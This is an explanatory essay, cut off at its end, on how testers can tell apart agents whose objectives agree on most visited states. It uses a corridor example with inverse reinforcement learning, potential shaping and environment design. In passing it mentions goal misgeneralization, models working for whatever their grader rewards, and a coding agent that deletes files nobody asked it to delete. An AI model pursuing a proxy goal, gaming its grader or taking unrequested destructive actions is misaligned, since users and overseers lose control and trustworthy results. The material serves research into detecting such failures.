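# How to tell apart agents whose objectives agree on almost every state they visit

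## Two agents that behave alike and want different things

An agent is anything that makes a sequence of choices, such as a robot crossing a warehouse, a program playing a video game, or a mouse in a maze. People usually explain those choices by the agent's objective, which is what the choices serve to bring about. But different objectives often call for the same choices, so two agents can act alike in nearly every situation they meet while pursuing different things. An observer will see the difference only in situations that rarely or never come up. Finding those situations is mainly a problem for machine learning, where it helps show whether a system has learned the goal its designers intended. Psychologists who study animals and economists who infer preferences from purchases face versions of the same problem.

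*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a simple example. An agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate with great skill to either a door or a red object. An observer couldn't have predicted which from its training record. Experimenters have since produced agents of this kind in a video game called CoinRun and in mazes containing cheese.

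### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act so as to collect reward. A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the cell it stands in. An *action* is a move available to it in that state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. It does not include the reward, so a tester can place agents with different objectives in the same environment, or place one agent in several. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also separates the environment from the reward, though it counts the discount, explained below, as part of the environment.

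A *reward function* represents the agent's objective by assigning numbers to states or actions. Saying that an agent wants something means that its policy maximises, exactly or nearly, the rewards it gets over time under some reward function, and implies nothing about feelings.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a *discount* once for each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through an example with a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end of a walk. At the outset, the reward is worth 0.86 if the walk takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read the discount as the chance that the run continues after each step, so a discount of 0.9 corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step. *Regret* is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the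 policy under test, so it is zero when the tested policy does as well as the best one.

### The corridor

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with an object x in cell 0 and an object y in cell 10. An agent starts somewhere in between and moves one cell left or right at each step. When it reaches either end, it collects its reward and the episode (one run from start to finish) ends. The discount factor is 0.9 per step. Agents A and B both value x at 1, but A values y at 0 and B values it at 0.8.

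Object x is p steps from cell p, so it is worth 0.9^p to both agents. Object y is 10 − p steps away. It is worth nothing to A and 0.8 × 0.9^(10−p) to B.

| Cell | Worth of x, to A and to B | Worth of y, to B | A walks to | B walks to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.310 | x | x |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.344 | x | x |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.383 | x | x |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.425 | x | x |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.472 | x | x |
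| 6 | 0.531 | 0.525 | x | x |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.583 | x | y |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.648 | x | y |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.720 | x | y |

B turns to y when 0.8 × 0.9^(10−p) exceeds 0.9^p, which works out to p greater than about 6.06. So B turns to y only from cells 7, 8 and 9. (Some textbooks leave the first step undiscounted. That multiplies every number in the table by the same factor and changes no choice.)

If both agents start in cell 6, each walks through 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to x and never enters cell 7. The same is true for every start from 1 to 6, because walking to x takes an agent further from the cells where the two disagree. Even a million such episodes would produce identical records for the two agents. Yet their policies differ in cells 7, 8 and 9, a third of the cells where an agent can start. These are *diverging states*, where the two policies act differently and the difference leads to a different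 outcome. Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who sees the agent's whole policy from one who sees only the paths it takes. The first would spot the difference between A and B at once.

B prefers y only where y is near enough for discounting to offset its lower value. Without discounting, B would prefer x from every cell, since 1 is more than 0.8 at any distance, and no starting cell in this corridor would separate the agents.

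The record from cells 1 to 6 still rules out any value of y above 0.81, because an agent with such a value would have turned right at cell 6. Any lower value remains possible. Some differences stay hidden even with all nine starts. An agent C that values x at 1 and y at 0.4 walks to x from every cell in this corridor, exactly as A does. If the corridor is lengthened to 21 cells, with y at the new far end, C turns to y from cell 15 onwards, while A still walks to x.

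Two agents can also behave alike when one pursues for itself what the other pursues only as a means. Every walk to x passes through cell 1, where neither agent collects anything. Reaching cell 1 is an *instrumental* objective, which an agent pursues because it leads to something else, while reaching x is a *terminal* objective, which the agent pursues for itself. A fourth agent, with cell 1 as its terminal objective, would take the same walk as far as cell 1. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained agent that pursued an instrumental objective as a terminal one. The agent received reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys brought no reward.

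*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives two general reasons why agents that behave alike may want different things. First, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so skill alone doesn't show what an agent wants. Second, agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. If that is right, capable agents with different final goals may look most alike while they are still acquiring the means to achieve them.

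### Three situations a tester may be in

How hard it is to separate A from B depends on what the tester has to hand.

Sometimes the tester can run both policies, as when an engineer compares last month's version of a system with this month's. The tester can then start both in the same state and compare what they do, without a theory of what either one wants. In the corridor, nine starts are enough to show whether the policies differ. Realistic environments have too many states to try them all, so the tester has to search for the few where the policies differ. The tester can do this with side-by-side runs or with adversarial search, in which a program looks for states that produce a disagreement. Finding such a state doesn't show why the policies differ, and a long run of agreement covers only the states that the runs reached.

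A different tester has one agent and a written-down reward, and wants to know whether the agent pursues that reward. Regret is the natural measure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms needed here. A *level* is one setting of the environment, such as a maze layout or, in the corridor, a starting cell. A *proxy goal* is a goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but very different behaviour in some new situations. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. If A's reward is the intended goal and B's is the proxy, starts 1 to 6 are non-distinguishing, and B has zero regret on all of them. From cells 7, 8 and 9, B walks to y and earns nothing under A's reward, so its regrets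 are 0.478, 0.430 and 0.387.

Average scores hide this difference. If one episode in a thousand starts in cells 7 to 9, B's average regret is about 0.0004, against a typical return of 0.7, so a tester who looks only at the mean score will pass B. Better evidence comes from searching for levels where regret is high, and from training experiments in which the experimenter has written down both the intended reward and its rival. Both methods depend on the written reward being right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is reliable in levels that distinguish the two objectives, but they concede that in practice reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

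Regret also depends on whose reward is used to measure it. In cell 7, A's regret under B's reward is 0.105, less than a quarter of B's regret under A's reward.

A tester is in the hardest position with one agent and no agreed reward, only rival guesses about what the agent wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) addresses this problem by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh's examples include an experimental psychologist trying to work out what motivates a mouse, and their remedy is to build the mouse another maze. In the corridor, a tester who suspects either A or B can calculate both optimal policies, see that they differ at cell 7, and start the agent there. One walk from that cell is enough to decide between the two guesses, which no number of walks from cell 3 would do.

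That only works if the truth is among the guesses. If the agent were C, the same tester would watch it walk to x, rule out B and wrongly conclude that it is A. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any inference from behaviour to reward also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the agent's policy follows from its reward, and that no simple model is right for human beings. Proofs about what behaviour can reveal are useful to a tester with rival guesses, as are experiments in which the tester chooses the environments or questions the agent. Much of the recent testing of language models also starts from rival guesses, for instance that a model is working for its user or for whatever its grader rewards.

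### A difference in objectives or a difference in competence

Suppose the tester starts an agent in cell 7 and it walks to y. It may want what B wants, or it may want what A wants and be bad at getting it. If all its training episodes began in cells 1 to 6, it has had no practice in cell 7, and its move there could be an accident of how training set an unused part of its policy. The states where objectives differ are often rare, so they are also where an agent has had the least chance to become competent.

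Langosco and colleagues distinguish agents by whether their capabilities and goals carry over to a new situation. Capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of the environment, and goals to the reward function. An agent gets stuck or flails about if its capabilities fail to carry over, but goes efficiently to the wrong place if only its goal fails to. They consider the second failure potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

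*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists reasons why an agent with a goal may still fall short of the best policy for it: training stopped too early, the agent was balancing several goals, or it learned in an environment slightly different from the one under analysis. In cell 6, B loses less than 0.007 by turning the wrong way. A slightly careless B would do that now and then, and a tester who assumed perfect play would conclude that B values y at more than 0.81. Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. An agent with A's objective that believed x to be in cell 10 would walk right from every cell. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out more generally that when an agent's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, its behaviour falls far short of determining which beliefs and goals to attribute to it.

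Some reward function fits any behaviour, so finding one that fits does not show what an agent wants. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* observes that even a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A useful test has to check whether an objective explains the agent's behaviour better than a list of its moves would.

Langosco and colleagues built a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent was pursuing one of a set of candidate objectives, or it was a "device", a policy that optimises nothing in particular. They calculate the path's probability under each explanation, averaged over the candidates and weighted by their prior plausibility. If the objectives explain the paths better on average, and the agent still scores badly on the intended reward, they count this as a failure of goals.

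The corridor is small enough to do this by hand. There are 512 devices, one for each way of fixing left or right in the nine cells, and we assume they are all equally plausible. The candidate objectives are A's and B's. We assume these are also equally plausible, and that an agent pursues its objective perfectly.

- A walk from cell 7 straight to y has probability 1/2 under the objectives and 1/8 under the devices. It looks purposeful, and the purpose is B's.
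- Endless shuttling between cells 7 and 6 has probability 0 under the objectives and 1/4 under the devices. That is incompetence.
- A walk from cell 6 to x has probability 1 under the objectives and 1/64 under the devices. It is strong evidence of competence, and it leaves A and B exactly as likely as they were before.

The verdicts depend on the starting assumptions. If half of the devices' prior weight is moved onto the single rule "left up to cell 6, right from cell 7", the walk from cell 7 to y has probability 9/16 under the devices and now counts as purposeless. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude more broadly from similar considerations that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. The arithmetic supports at least a weaker conclusion, that a tester who reports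 that an agent has the wrong goal should also report which alternatives that goal was compared with.

Outside toy environments nobody can enumerate the devices, so the judgement becomes a rule of thumb. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents involving AI systems, considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing an objective at odds with the user's, or it may have misread or forgotten its instructions. The study instructs its classifier to assume a mundane error when in doubt. This guards against false alarms but misses any agent whose different objective leads to behaviour that looks like a mistake.

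## What behaviour in a single environment reveals about a reward function

Suppose a tester watches one agent in one environment, knows how the environment works, and assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for its reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with the behaviour the tester sees. There are usually infinitely many. Some differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, but others, such as A's and B's, would lead to different behaviour somewhere the tester hasn't looked.

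### The rewards that fit a policy

In the notation of Amin and Singh, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is a list of numbers, one per state, and the agent receives reward R(s) when it arrives in state s. P_a is a table whose row for state s gives the probability of landing in each state after taking action a there. P_π is the same kind of table for an agent that follows its policy π. The discount is γ, and I is the identity matrix.

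The inverse equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² and so on, so multiplying it by R gives the value of each state, which is the reward for arriving there plus the discounted rewards that the policy collects afterwards. Multiplying these values by P_a gives what the agent can expect if it takes action a once and then returns to its policy, and multiplying them by P_π gives what it can expect if it always follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, brings a gain. This is enough for optimality, because if no single departure helps, no series of them does either.

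In the corridor, suppose for now that only x and y carry reward. A walks left from every cell. At cell 6, the condition holds because the value of cell 5 (0.590) is higher than the value of cell 7 (0.478). The condition is strictest at cell 9, where one step right would reach y. Walking left from there is optimal only if the reward at y is at most 0.430 times the reward at x.

For a known environment and policy, the tables contain only fixed numbers, so each inequality requires a weighted sum of rewards to be at least zero. The reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary in the space of all reward functions. If the tester also limits how large any reward can be, the reward functions that satisfy every inequality form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces.

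With only two rewards, each between 0 and 1, the polytope is small enough to draw. In coordinates (value of x, value of y), A's complete policy narrows the possible rewards to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.430). This triangle contains A's rewards and also those of C, which values y at 0.4. B's complete policy narrows them to a thinner triangle, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0.656) and (1, 0.81). B's policy constrains y more tightly because B changes direction partway along the corridor, and the place where it turns limits the value of y from both sides.

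Both triangles have a corner at (0, 0), the reward function that is zero everywhere. It belongs to every such polytope, since putting R = 0 into the condition gives 0 ≥ 0. Every choice earns the same under this reward, so all behaviour is optimal. Normalising the rewards doesn't solve this. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward. But a reward spread evenly over all states and actions still meets both requirements, and it explains behaviour no better than the zero reward does.

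### What walks from cells 1 to 6 leave open

A tester who sees only paths doesn't know what the agent would do in the cells it never entered. Amin and Singh therefore keep a reward function if at least one complete policy satisfies the condition and matches the agent's moves in the states it visited. After walks from cells 1 to 6, the tester may assign any moves to cells 7, 8 and 9 that help satisfy the condition.

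For A's reward, we fill in the actions in cells 7, 8 and 9 with "left". Cell 5 is then worth 0.112 more than cell 7, so left is the better move from cell 6, and it is also better in every other cell. For B's reward, we fill in the same actions with "right". Cell 7 is then worth 0.583 and cell 5 is worth 0.590, so left is still the better move from cell 6, by 0.007. From cell 7, moving right leads to a cell worth 0.648, while moving left leads to one worth 0.531. Right is better by wider margins in cells 8 and 9. Both reward functions are therefore in the consistent set.

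Here the set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.81). Watching A start from cell 7 would lower the top corner to 0.656, which would exclude B. A start from cell 8 would lower it to 0.531, and one from cell 9 to 0.430. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that the set becomes strictly smaller if a new demonstrator is optimal and visits a state-action pair that no earlier demonstrator visited.

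These limits on y depend on the assumption that only the two ends carry reward. Without it, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the rewards can be almost anything in states that an optimal agent could reach but doesn't visit, provided that the steps leading there carry a large enough penalty to keep the agent away. An agent could value y at 5, five times as much as x, and still make the same walks as A, including going to x from cells 1 to 6, if each step from cell 6 to cell 7 carried a penalty of 3.1.

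Researchers who need a single answer usually add a rule for choosing one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes several. Two well-known methods choose the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin. Applied to B's walks from cells 1 to 6, that rule ranks A's reward above B's own. The two rewards give equal margins in cells 1 to 5, but at cell 6 the margin is 0.112 under A's and 0.007 under B's. The rule has no evidence about y, so it selects A's reward only because the margin is wider. Shehab and colleagues prefer rewards that change as seldom as possible over time, or that combine as few underlying features as possible. That is reasonable when the tester has an independent reason to expect a simple reward, but the walks don't provide one.

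### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described *potential shaping*, a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is zero for states where the episode ends. It then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.

Take A's reward and give cell 1 a potential of 0.5, with zero everywhere else. Each step into cell 1 now pays an extra 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and each step out of it costs 0.5. Leaving the first step undiscounted, an agent that starts in cell 1 has these returns:

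| Route from cell 1 | Return under A's reward | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to x | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| To cell 2, back to cell 1, then to x | 0.81 | −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.31 |

Both returns fall by 0.5, so the direct route's return is still higher by 0.19. From cell 2, the walk to x returns 0.9 before and after the change. Along any route, the potentials of later states cancel because the bonus for entering a state exactly offsets, after discounting, the penalty for leaving it. The return therefore falls by the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does next.

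An agent with the shaped reward would behave as A does in every environment with the same discount, even though someone reading that reward might conclude that the agent values cell 1 for its own sake. A tester who wants to predict behaviour can therefore ignore the difference between the two rewards.

Shaping changes the returns of all walks from a given cell by the same amount. Replacing A's reward with B's raises the returns of walks that end at y and does not change the others, so the difference between A and B is not due to shaping.

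### Why choice probabilities help

If an agent always picks the best option, its choices show which option that is but not how much better it is than the alternatives. The choices of an agent that sometimes picks a worse option can show both.

In cell 5, x is worth 0.590 to both agents, while y is worth 0.472 to B and nothing to A. Suppose that the agent chooses once between x and y and then walks straight to whichever it picked. Suppose also that it picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × worth). The number β is the *inverse temperature*. At zero the agent picks at random, and as β grows it settles on the better option. The probability of picking y is then

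1 / (1 + exp(β × (worth of x − worth of y))).

With β = 5, A picks y about 5% of the time and B about 36%. Both usually pick x, and would always pick it if they chose perfectly. In twenty choices, A would pick y about once and B about seven times. If the tester starts with even odds between the two, roughly ten choices by B, or seventeen by A, will typically bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the correct agent.

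C picks y about 15% of the time, so the tester can now distinguish C from A without lengthening the corridor, and can even infer the value of y from that frequency.

But the tester has to know the agent's inverse temperature, β. If A had a β of 1 instead of 5, it would pick y in cell 5 exactly as often as B does. A second cell could tell them apart, since in cell 3 this A would pick y about 33% of the time and B about 15%. That works only if β is the same in both cells. Even then, the overall scale of the rewards is undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the corridor, the scale is fixed by setting the reward for x to 1.

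Telling A and B apart can also take an impractical number of choices. With an inverse temperature of 20, B would pick y from cell 2 about once in 11,000 choices, and A about once in 11 million. Infinite data would reveal the difference, but a tester with a thousand observations would almost certainly see x in all or nearly all of them.

The hardest requirement to check is that the agent makes mistakes in this way. Suppose instead that it chooses perfectly nine times in ten and tosses a coin the rest of the time. Then A, B and C all pick y from cell 5 5% of the time, so the frequency doesn't show how much any of them values y. A tester who assumed the exponential rule with β = 5 would conclude that all three were A. Skalse and colleagues warn that mistakes reveal the size of a preference under the exponential rule but not under many other kinds of noise.

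### The exact result for entropy-regularised agents

The cell 5 calculation treats the whole walk as one decision. An *entropy-regularised agent* makes a probabilistic choice at every step, taking into account that its later choices will also be probabilistic. Besides its reward, it receives a bonus for varied choices, equal to their entropy multiplied by the temperature, which is the inverse of β. It chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability.

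Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that could produce a given policy of this kind. They assume that the tester knows the policy, the environment and the temperature. Let v assign any number to each state. At a temperature of 1, exactly one reward function then fits both the policy and that choice of v:

f(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

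Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action may lead to. The value v(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from state s onwards, including the bonus.

The formula for f comes from rearranging the equation for an action's log-probability, which equals the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. Cao and colleagues also have to prove that, for every v, an agent with the resulting reward has v as its value and π as its policy. They show that the largest gap between the agent's true value and v is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the gap must be zero in every state.

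Suppose an agent in cell 5 steps left 90% of the time and right 10%. The logarithms of those probabilities are −0.105 and −2.303. If v is zero everywhere, the rewards equal these logarithms, and the agent prefers stepping left for its immediate reward and never looks ahead. If v is instead 3 in cell 5, 3.216 in cell 4 and 0.775 in cell 6, both steps have zero reward, to within rounding, and the agent usually goes left only because cell 4 has a higher value than cell 6. Its behaviour in cell 5 is the same under both explanations. Cao and colleagues see separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental difficulty of IRL, and they point out that many methods tacitly assume that the agent never looks ahead.

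They also make the result intuitive by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value of v per state. The corridor has nine starting cells and two moves, so there are eighteen unknown rewards, nine independent probabilities and nine free numbers.

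This is much less ambiguity than a perfect agent leaves. Replacing one v with another changes the reward only by a potential-shaping term, so all the rewards that fit are shaped versions of one another. Because A, B and C are not related in this way, a tester who knew an entropy-regularised agent's full policy and temperature could tell which of the three it was without leaving the original corridor.

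Knowing the full policy is a strong assumption. One can estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, but the estimate is reliable only for states the agent visits often. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) works from the agent's paths instead and extends the result to environments with infinitely many states and actions, for episodes of fixed length. In this setting, two rewards produce the same probabilities over paths exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus changes confined to events of probability zero.

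In the corridor, an entropy-regularised agent that starts in cell 6 will sometimes stray into cell 7, and occasionally reach y. Its walks therefore provide evidence from cells that a perfect agent never enters. But if a wall stood between cells 6 and 7, an agent starting on the left could never reach y. Even infinitely many walks would not determine the value of y, so A's and B's rewards would again fit equally well.

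Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how quickly the estimates improve when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and every weight has some effect on the paths. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed paths, so halving the error takes about four times as many paths. In deterministic environments where the model is right, no method can do substantially better. However, this measure of error counts each mistake according to how strongly it affects the paths, so it can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong about a reward that hardly influences behaviour in the tested environment. The value of y is such a reward for an agent that rarely strays towards it.

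### When the remaining ambiguity matters

A reward function is *partially identifiable* if the evidence narrows it down without determining it uniquely. Whether that is a problem depends on what the tester wants to use the reward function for. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating the evidence and the result the tester needs as two things computed from the reward function. The evidence is sufficient if any two reward functions that produce the same evidence also produce the same result.

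Walks by perfect agents starting from cells 1 to 6 are enough to predict more walks from those cells, but not a walk from cell 7. A's full policy is enough to predict a walk from cell 7, but not walks in the 21-cell corridor, where A and C behave differently.

The same test can rank kinds of evidence. Besides watching an agent act, a researcher can ask a person to compare pairs of paths, which is a common way of learning rewards. Skalse and colleagues find that, given unlimited comparisons, a rater whose mistakes follow the exponential rule reveals more than a rater who never errs. If the first rater compares path fragments of every length, the error rates determine the reward of every possible step. The rater who never errs reveals only an ordering. For example, a ranking of x above y and y above nothing fits both B, which values y at 0.8, and C, which values it at 0.4. Yet B would choose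 y for certain over an even chance of x, while C would take the gamble.

Nearly all the kinds of evidence that Skalse and colleagues examine are enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. The notable exception is the consistent rater, because ranking outcomes isn't enough to choose between gambles on them. Combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But within a single environment, most kinds seem to allow similar sets of reward functions, so adding a second kind may not help much.

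Using an inferred reward function in another environment is much riskier, even if it fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Suppose an action leads to a red or a green room with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to both rooms, and another assigns 2 to the red room and 0 to the green. The action's expected reward is 1 under both functions, so the agent's choices in this environment cannot distinguish them, however noisy those choices are. If someone then locks the red room, so that the action always leads to the green one, its expected reward is 1 under the first function and 0 under the second.

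Skalse and colleagues prove that reward functions that an agent's choices cannot distinguish in one environment can differ by any amount in another. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, and we choose any average reward for each action whose consequences differ between them. Some reward function has exactly those averages in the second environment and matches the true one on everything the agent's choices could reveal in the first. The theorem requires that rewards can vary with the state the agent lands in. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this source of ambiguity disappears, though shaping remains. For these simpler rewards, Cao and colleagues show that observing an entropy-regularised agent in a second, sufficiently different environment is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

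## Choosing environments that make objectives come apart

A tester who can rebuild the corridor can tell A from B without starting either of them in cells 7 to 9. Suppose the tester walls off the last step to x and adds a detour, with no reward in its cells, that makes every walk to x three steps longer. From cell 5, x is then eight steps away and worth 0.430 to both agents. Object y is still five steps away and worth 0.472 to B, so B turns round and walks to y. A has nothing to gain at y, so it takes the detour to x.

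The detour length at which an agent turns to y also shows how much the agent values y. Cell 5 is in the middle of the original corridor, so an agent that starts there and faces a detour of k steps turns to y exactly when it values y at more than 0.9^k. B turns to y when the detour is three steps but not when it is two, so it values y at between 0.729 and 0.81. Agent C, which values y at 0.4, turns only when the detour is at least nine steps, and A never turns.

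Amin and Singh turned this idea into a general method. The tester watches the same agent in a series of chosen environments. The reward functions that fit its behaviour in each environment form a polytope, and the tester keeps only those that lie in every polytope. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a spot x, wherever it starts, and sometimes passes another spot, y, on the way. It may care only about x, or it may like y a little too. When the tester moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it likes y too.

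### Differences that no environment can reveal

Some differences between reward functions cannot be detected in any environment. Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if the same policies are optimal for both in every environment with the same states. They prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when multiplying every reward in one by a positive number and then adding a constant gives the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives the second set.

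They call this ambiguity *representational*. Since it never affects behaviour, they treat all equivalent reward functions as one objective, scaled so that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Potential shaping adds no further ambiguity here, because their rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, while a shaping term also depends on the state it leaves.

The added constant is harmless only if runs never end. In the corridor, reaching either end stops the run, so an agent that paced up and down forever would keep collecting a bonus of 0.2 per step. That bonus would be worth 2 in total, more than x is worth.

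The other kind of ambiguity is *experimental*. Two reward functions that aren't equivalent may both fit everything the tester has seen so far, but the tester could tell them apart in some other environment. The ambiguity between A, B and C is of this kind.

All behaviour is optimal under the zero reward, so no experiment can rule it out. An agent with that reward might happen to act like B in every environment the tester builds. Any method that always recognised such an agent would therefore misidentify the real B. For this reason, Amin and Singh require a method to find the right objective only for agents that aren't indifferent among behaviours.

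### Two binary searches

Amin and Singh show that a tester can find an agent's objective to any desired precision with a short series of experiments, if the tester can build any environment on a fixed set of states. That includes environments in which a single action carries the agent from any state to any other.

The tester first looks for the most rewarding state by sorting the states into pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state. If the agent stays, its current state is at least as rewarding as the partner. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the list of candidates. With 1,024 states, ten experiments leave a single best state. The tester can find the worst state with another ten experiments, this time keeping the less rewarding state of each pair.

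The tester then offers gambles. The agent can never leave the best or the worst state. In every other state, one action keeps the agent there for good, and the other sends it to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. The agent takes the gamble when that probability is higher than the current state's value on the scale from 0 to 1. If the tester sets the probability at the midpoint of the range in which the value can lie, the agent's choice halves that range. The tester can set a different probability in each state, so a single experiment halves the range for all of them. Seven experiments narrow each range to 1/128, which is finer than 0.01.

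For 1,024 states, the total is 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 experiments. The number grows like log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Doubling the number of states adds two experiments, and halving the permitted error adds one.

In the corridor, the tester would ask each agent to choose between y for certain and a gamble with some chance of x. The first question, with an even chance of x, separates B from C. B then prefers y to a 75% chance of x but not to an 87.5% chance. After seven such questions, the tester knows that B values y between 0.797 and 0.805.

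The figure of 27 environments depends on seeing what the agent would do in all 1,024 states of each one. A tester who sees one walk at a time would have to start the agent about 9,200 times: 1,023 to find the best state, 1,023 to find the worst, and seven for each of the other 1,022. The number of starts grows in proportion to the number of states, so the logarithmic saving disappears.

### Choosing from the environments at hand

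A tester may not be able to create every environment. Someone who builds mazes, for example, can add and remove walls but can't make one step carry a mouse from corner to corner. For a tester with a fixed list of possible environments, Amin and Singh propose a *greedy* rule, which looks only one experiment ahead. It measures progress by the volume cut from the polytope of rewards consistent with what the agent has done so far. For each environment on the list, the tester calculates how much volume an experiment there is guaranteed to remove, whichever of the remaining rewards the agent has and whichever optimal policy it follows. The tester runs the experiment with the largest guaranteed reduction, updates the polytope and repeats.

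A greedy tester loses little by looking only one step ahead. Suppose an ideal strategy could guarantee to remove a volume V in n experiments. An experiment never removes more volume later than it would have earlier, because the tester may already have excluded some of the same rewards. So in every round, some environment on the list closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap between the greedy tester and the ideal one. If n is 5, the gap shrinks by at least a fifth each round, and 23 rounds bring it below 1% of its original size. In general, the greedy tester comes within ε of V after n ln(V/ε) experiments.

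Even a small region could still contain both A's reward and B's, so reducing the volume doesn't always tell the agents apart. But the tester can also weight rewards by their prior plausibility. If A's and B's rewards have all the weight, the greedy rule selects an environment in which the two agents would behave differently.

Amin and Singh tried the rule on simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells. One randomly chosen cell carried a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1. The agent's discount factor was 0.8. The tester could change only the walls, and saw the agent's full policy in each maze. The error was the largest mistake about any cell's reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

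With a single maze, the lowest error was above 5 across 100 random mazes and a range of settings for the rule that picks one reward from the consistent set. When the maze changed every round, the error after 25 rounds was 0.97 with the better of two ways of drawing random mazes, and 0.27 when the greedy rule chose the mazes. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 rounds.

An estimate that included the reward of 10 but missed all five smaller rewards would have an error of 1, so an average error of 0.97 is no evidence that the tester had found the smaller ones. An error of 0.27 is small enough to tell a cell worth 1 from an empty one. The random mazes also seemed to stop helping, perhaps because they had already revealed everything that typical random mazes can. The greedy tester achieved its result with a rough version of the rule, which compared only ten candidate mazes per round and estimated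 volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how a teacher who knows the reward can convey it efficiently to a learner through feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out wrong rewards if a second environment has feature trade-offs that the first lacks.

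Their method greedily selects environments first and then feedback within them. In small grid worlds, demonstrations from an average of 4.3 out of 50 environments supplied every constraint available from the whole training set. The learned reward then gave zero regret in held-out layouts, while the same amount of feedback spread at random left substantial regret. A tester who doesn't know the reward can't select environments this way, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen environments may be enough.

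### When two environments are enough

The methods above need a series of experiments because each choice by a perfect agent carries little information. Cao and colleagues compare an entropy-regularised agent's policies in two environments and prove that the second environment can be enough.

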